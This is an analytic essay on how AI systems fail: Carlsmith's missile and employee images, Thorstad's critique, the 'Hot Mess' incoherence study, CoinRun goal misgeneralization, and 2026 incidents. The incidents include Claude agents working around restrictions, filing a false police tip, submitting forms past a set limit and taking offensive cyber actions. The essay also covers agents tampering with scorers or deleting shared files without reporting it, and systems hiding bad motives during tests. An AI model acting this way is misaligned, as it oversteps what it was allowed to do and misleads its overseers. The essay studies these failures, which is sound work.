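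In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the step from a wrong objective to a disastrous pursuit of power needs much more support. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity to increase tea drinking. An agent will not necessarily seize power just because power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A system would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or cared so much about something else that it would accept that disempowerment.

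The missile image makes this objection easy to overlook. A missile has nothing to weigh against hitting its single target, which is either right or wrong, whereas a system with many goals can be misaligned to any degree. Thorstad's criticism is compatible with Carlsmith's definition, and the grid example already shows that a system can be misaligned without threatening humanity. The dispute is about how bad AI systems' objectives are likely to be in practice, and the missile image provides no evidence about that.

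Thorstad doubts that they will be very bad, partly because language models understand what people mean so well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model is unlike the missile, but weaker evidence that it is unlike the thief, who could give the same answer.

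### The employee in Carlsmith's later work

Carlsmith cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume, but the definition of misaligned behaviour that Thorstad quotes from the 2025 version is unchanged. Of the two images, Carlsmith has developed the dishonest employee further. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his previous work. For an AI system to seek power, its reasons in favour have to outweigh all its reasons against.

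He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. Suppose she values keeping her job at 60 points, a successful theft at 70 after allowing for her scruples, and failure at 0. At even odds the theft is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35 points, less than her job, so she stays honest. If a security flaw raises her chance of success to 0.9, the theft is worth 63 points and she goes ahead, although her motives have not changed.

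The company could therefore protect itself by improving its security as well as by hiring more scrupulous people. Carlsmith calls the first approach option control and the second motivation control. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith made the same point about an office worker tempted to embezzle, whose employer does not rely on good character alone. Option control works on missiles too. The Super Sabre Society notes that pilots now train with dummy missiles that have live seekers but no motors.

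The talk also notes that someone who wants a cup of coffee in the next five minutes has no use for becoming president, because it would take too long. A missile seconds from its target would likewise have little use for power, even if it could plan.

In the sixth essay of the series, Carlsmith describes what he considers the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe motives. Developers can't safely test whether a system would take over the world if it had the chance, because the test would have to give it that chance. They have to infer the answer from safer situations, where a system with bad motives might behave well on purpose. By contrast, engineers can test whether a missile will chase flares by firing it at an unmanned target that releases some, and the missile can't deliberately perform better during the test.

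## Whether AI systems fail like the missile or like the meltdown

Developers can give an AI system the same ordinary task many times and see how it fails. If misaligned behaviour is like a missile pursuing the wrong target, a misaligned system should fail in much the same way each time. A system that merely breaks down might do something different on every attempt.

Statisticians have a standard way to separate these patterns. Suppose a gun fires many shots at one point. The bias is the distance from that point to the centre of the shots, and the variance is the average squared distance of the shots from their own centre. Then:

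average squared error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / average squared error

If a gun's shots centre on a spot 100 metres from the intended point, with a spread (standard deviation) of 10 metres, the average squared error is 100² + 10² = 10,100 square metres. Incoherence, the share of this error that comes from variance, is 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. If a second gun's shots centre only 10 metres off but have a spread of 100 metres, the average squared error is the same, but incoherence is about 99 per cent. Adjusting the sights would remove about 99 per cent of the first gun's squared error but only about 1 per cent of the second's.

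### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to language models. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In the summer of 2025 the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

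The team generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For software, they compared the list of tests that the model's code passed with a list in which every test is passed. Suppose the code fails two out of ten tests on every attempt. If it fails the same two each time, incoherence is zero. If it fails a random two each time, the average error is the same, but incoherence is 80 per cent.

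For multiple-choice questions, the team compared probabilities using several formulas, and the level of incoherence depends heavily on the formula. A model that picks one of four answers at random scores 50 per cent on the formula closest to squared error, but about 93 per cent on the paper's main one. The trends were similar under all the formulas and are more informative than the levels.

The clearest trend was that incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task and with every model. Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and it reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

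Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If bias² falls from 50 to 10 and variance from 50 to 30, the total error drops from 100 to 40, but incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

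Hägele and colleagues found something similar when they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

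Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as expected in theory. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging four answers cuts incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent. Averaging is little help when an AI system acts in the world, because it often can't undo its first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their blog post about the paper imagines an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Carlsmith also used a meltdown as an example, but Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to resemble one.

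The paper makes an important exception for goals that people train into a system by mistake. The researchers believe their own tasks did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing. Where training does, they worry that the resulting bias would become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect fewer missile-like failures when developers choose a bad reward.

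### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user RobertM objected that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence would be close to 100 per cent, but this doesn't show that it would be bad at pursuing goals that conflict with ours. RobertM also thought the results on model size leaned the other way. With Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

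Members of the team replied under the post. One agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The team revised the blog post, changing "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence", and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". But another member defended the main argument, saying that if RobertM's imaginary model pursued an unintended goal, that goal would at least vary between copies and over time.

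They also disagreed about AI systems that hide bad motives. RobertM complained that the paper ignores such systems, and told another commenter that one could look incoherent but friendly while anyone was measuring it. The team member argued that it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, and so would show up as bias. RobertM seems right about the experiments in the paper, since a system that deliberately behaves well during tests adds no bias to the results.

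*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the finding that answers vary more when the reasoning is longer. A short chain of reasoning might plausibly support only one or two of the four answer options, while longer chains could support any of them. If so, the questions themselves would make longer attempts vary more, whatever model was answering. The correlation would still hold, but it would reveal less about the models. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single figure for incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies.

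### Consistent ignorance and predictable meltdowns

Even a perfect measurement of incoherence would not settle whether AI systems fail in the way Carlsmith describes, because a consistent error doesn't always come from a wrong objective. A model whose objective is to answer correctly may still give the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 because it has learned a false fact. Its error is then all bias. In the example of the guns, shots could land 100 metres from the target because someone knocked the sights out of line or because the gunner was aiming at a different building.

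A wrong objective can also show up as variance. If an employee steals on a fraction p of attempts, and each attempt is scored 1 for theft and 0 otherwise, the average squared error is p and bias² is p². The variance is therefore p − p², and incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is 1 − p. An employee who steals once in 100 attempts scores 99 per cent because the thefts are rare. But if that attempt was the only unsupervised one, and the employee always steals when unsupervised, a test of only unsupervised attempts would give an incoherence of zero.

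Meltdowns aren't necessarily random. If operators of identical reactors made the same mistakes under the same conditions, the fuel might melt in much the same way each time. Carlsmith's contrast depends on whether anything steers towards the bad outcome, which repetition alone can't show. A better test is to put an obstacle in the way and see whether the system goes round it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare AI to a nuclear reactor, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that by default people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. They use the Chernobyl accident to illustrate how hard it is to engineer something that can run out of control faster than its operators can react. The comparison is compatible with Carlsmith's view because it concerns how hard the builders'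 job is, and a system that escaped their control could still pursue the wrong target with great skill.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An older experiment is a clear example of skilled pursuit of something unintended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. Agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

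The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had always led to the same behaviour.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, shows how the success rate can mislead. It trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because an agent heading right often picks up the coin in passing. The remaining 3.63 percentage points could have come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin apparently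 had some influence on them, though not enough to make them collect it reliably.

These agents had a wrong objective by most tests. The coin was in plain view, and they still had the skill to cross the level. The failure is also mostly bias, as a commenter noted under RobertM's post. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but the researchers had arranged the training to make it easy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over just the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere.

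### Incidents and cheating in 2026

More recent evidence comes from systems that can use websites and computers. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anderson (2026) covered two of the incidents for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

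In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, the model competently filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It may not have realised that real detectives would receive the tip, which would make this a competence failure. Or it may have realised this and given the task priority, which would be a problem with its objectives. The instructions also contributed to the failure, since they sent the model to random pages without ensuring that every page was suitable.

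In the other incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to stop just before submission. This was a competence failure if the model lost track of where to stop, and a fault in its objectives if it put finishing the job above the limit. Repeating the task would show how often this happens, but deciding between the explanations would also require evidence of whether the model was still keeping track of the limit.

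There is better evidence from another set of incidents, which involved cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic altered the transcript of one to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, which is close to testing what the model would do with the information it had lacked. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. A false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Anthropic called the actions misaligned. But it also found that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, never tried to hide the evidence, and in some cases tried to stop the task. This is more like the missile than the dishonest employee, because the models kept to their assigned target and gave too little weight to the other harm they might cause.

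One of the 17 benchmarks in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The benchmark covers 20 models and averages each model's share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

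An agent that tampers with its scorer is skillfully pursuing a score that its developers meant only as a measure of success. That fits Carlsmith's image well, and Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of failure to persist. Other cases are less clear. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. If the agent knew about the other team, it had the wrong priorities, but if it never checked, it may just have been careless.

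The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. This definition covers what the model did but not why, so a finding of cheating doesn't show whether the model failed like the missile or like the meltdown.

An average rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model with a rate of 62.8 per cent might cheat every time in some scenarios and never in others, so its incoherence within each scenario would be zero. Or it might cheat on 62.8 per cent of attempts in every scenario, which would give an incoherence of about 37 per cent. Gray Swan ran each variant five times, so its individual results could help distinguish these patterns. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that how often a model cheats depends on how its developer trained it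 as well as on the task.
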